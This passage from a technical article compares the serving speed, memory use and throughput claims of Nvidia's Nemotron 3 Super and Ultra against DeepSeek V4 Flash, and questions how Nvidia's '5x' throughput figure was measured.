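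Ultra is closer to these models in size, so its speed is better evidence for the design. Before its release, one host served it at over 300 tokens per second and another at over 400. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* later listed it at around 183, still well above the DeepSeek range. However, output speed also depends on the hardware and on how many users a host puts on each chip.

For someone considering Super, the more interesting rival is DeepSeek V4 Flash. It has almost the same number of active parameters, so the arithmetic per token should be similar for short texts, but it needs more memory. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) lists V4 Flash, stored in a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, at 148.7, apparently in binary gigabytes. That would be about 160 GB, twice the size of Super's NVFP4 files.

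V4 Flash would nearly fill a B200's memory, while Super would leave about 100 GB for users' caches. Super should therefore serve more people per chip, at least on a small server. Whether that makes up for V4 Flash's 11-point lead on the Intelligence Index depends on the task. Measuring the difference in serving capacity would require testing both models on the same hardware.

### Five times the previous Super

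Nvidia claims "up to 5x higher throughput" than the previous Nemotron Super in its general launch post, *Nemotron 3 Super*, but "over 5x" in its post for developers. Five is therefore the maximum in one post and the minimum in the other. Neither post gives the text lengths, chip, number format or number of users, so nobody can repeat the test.

A large gain is still plausible. The previous Super, presumably the 49-billion-parameter model based on Llama, used all its parameters for every token. The new one uses 12.7 billion, which cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 3.9, before counting any gains from 4-bit numbers, MTP or the smaller cache. But it has about 2.5 times as many parameters in total, and a busy server has to read most of them at each step. The gain is likely to be greatest for long texts and on new chips.

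The public measurements don't settle the matter. Vultr, a cloud company, recorded 1,587 tokens per second for the 49-billion-parameter model on a B200 at roughly half its peak throughput, which implies a peak of about 3,200. zhujun98 measured 4,000 for the new model, only 1.25 times as much, but that test stopped at 64 requests with throughput still rising, and the two tests used different workloads. A proper check would run both models on the same chip with the same texts, first in the same number format and then in the best format for each.
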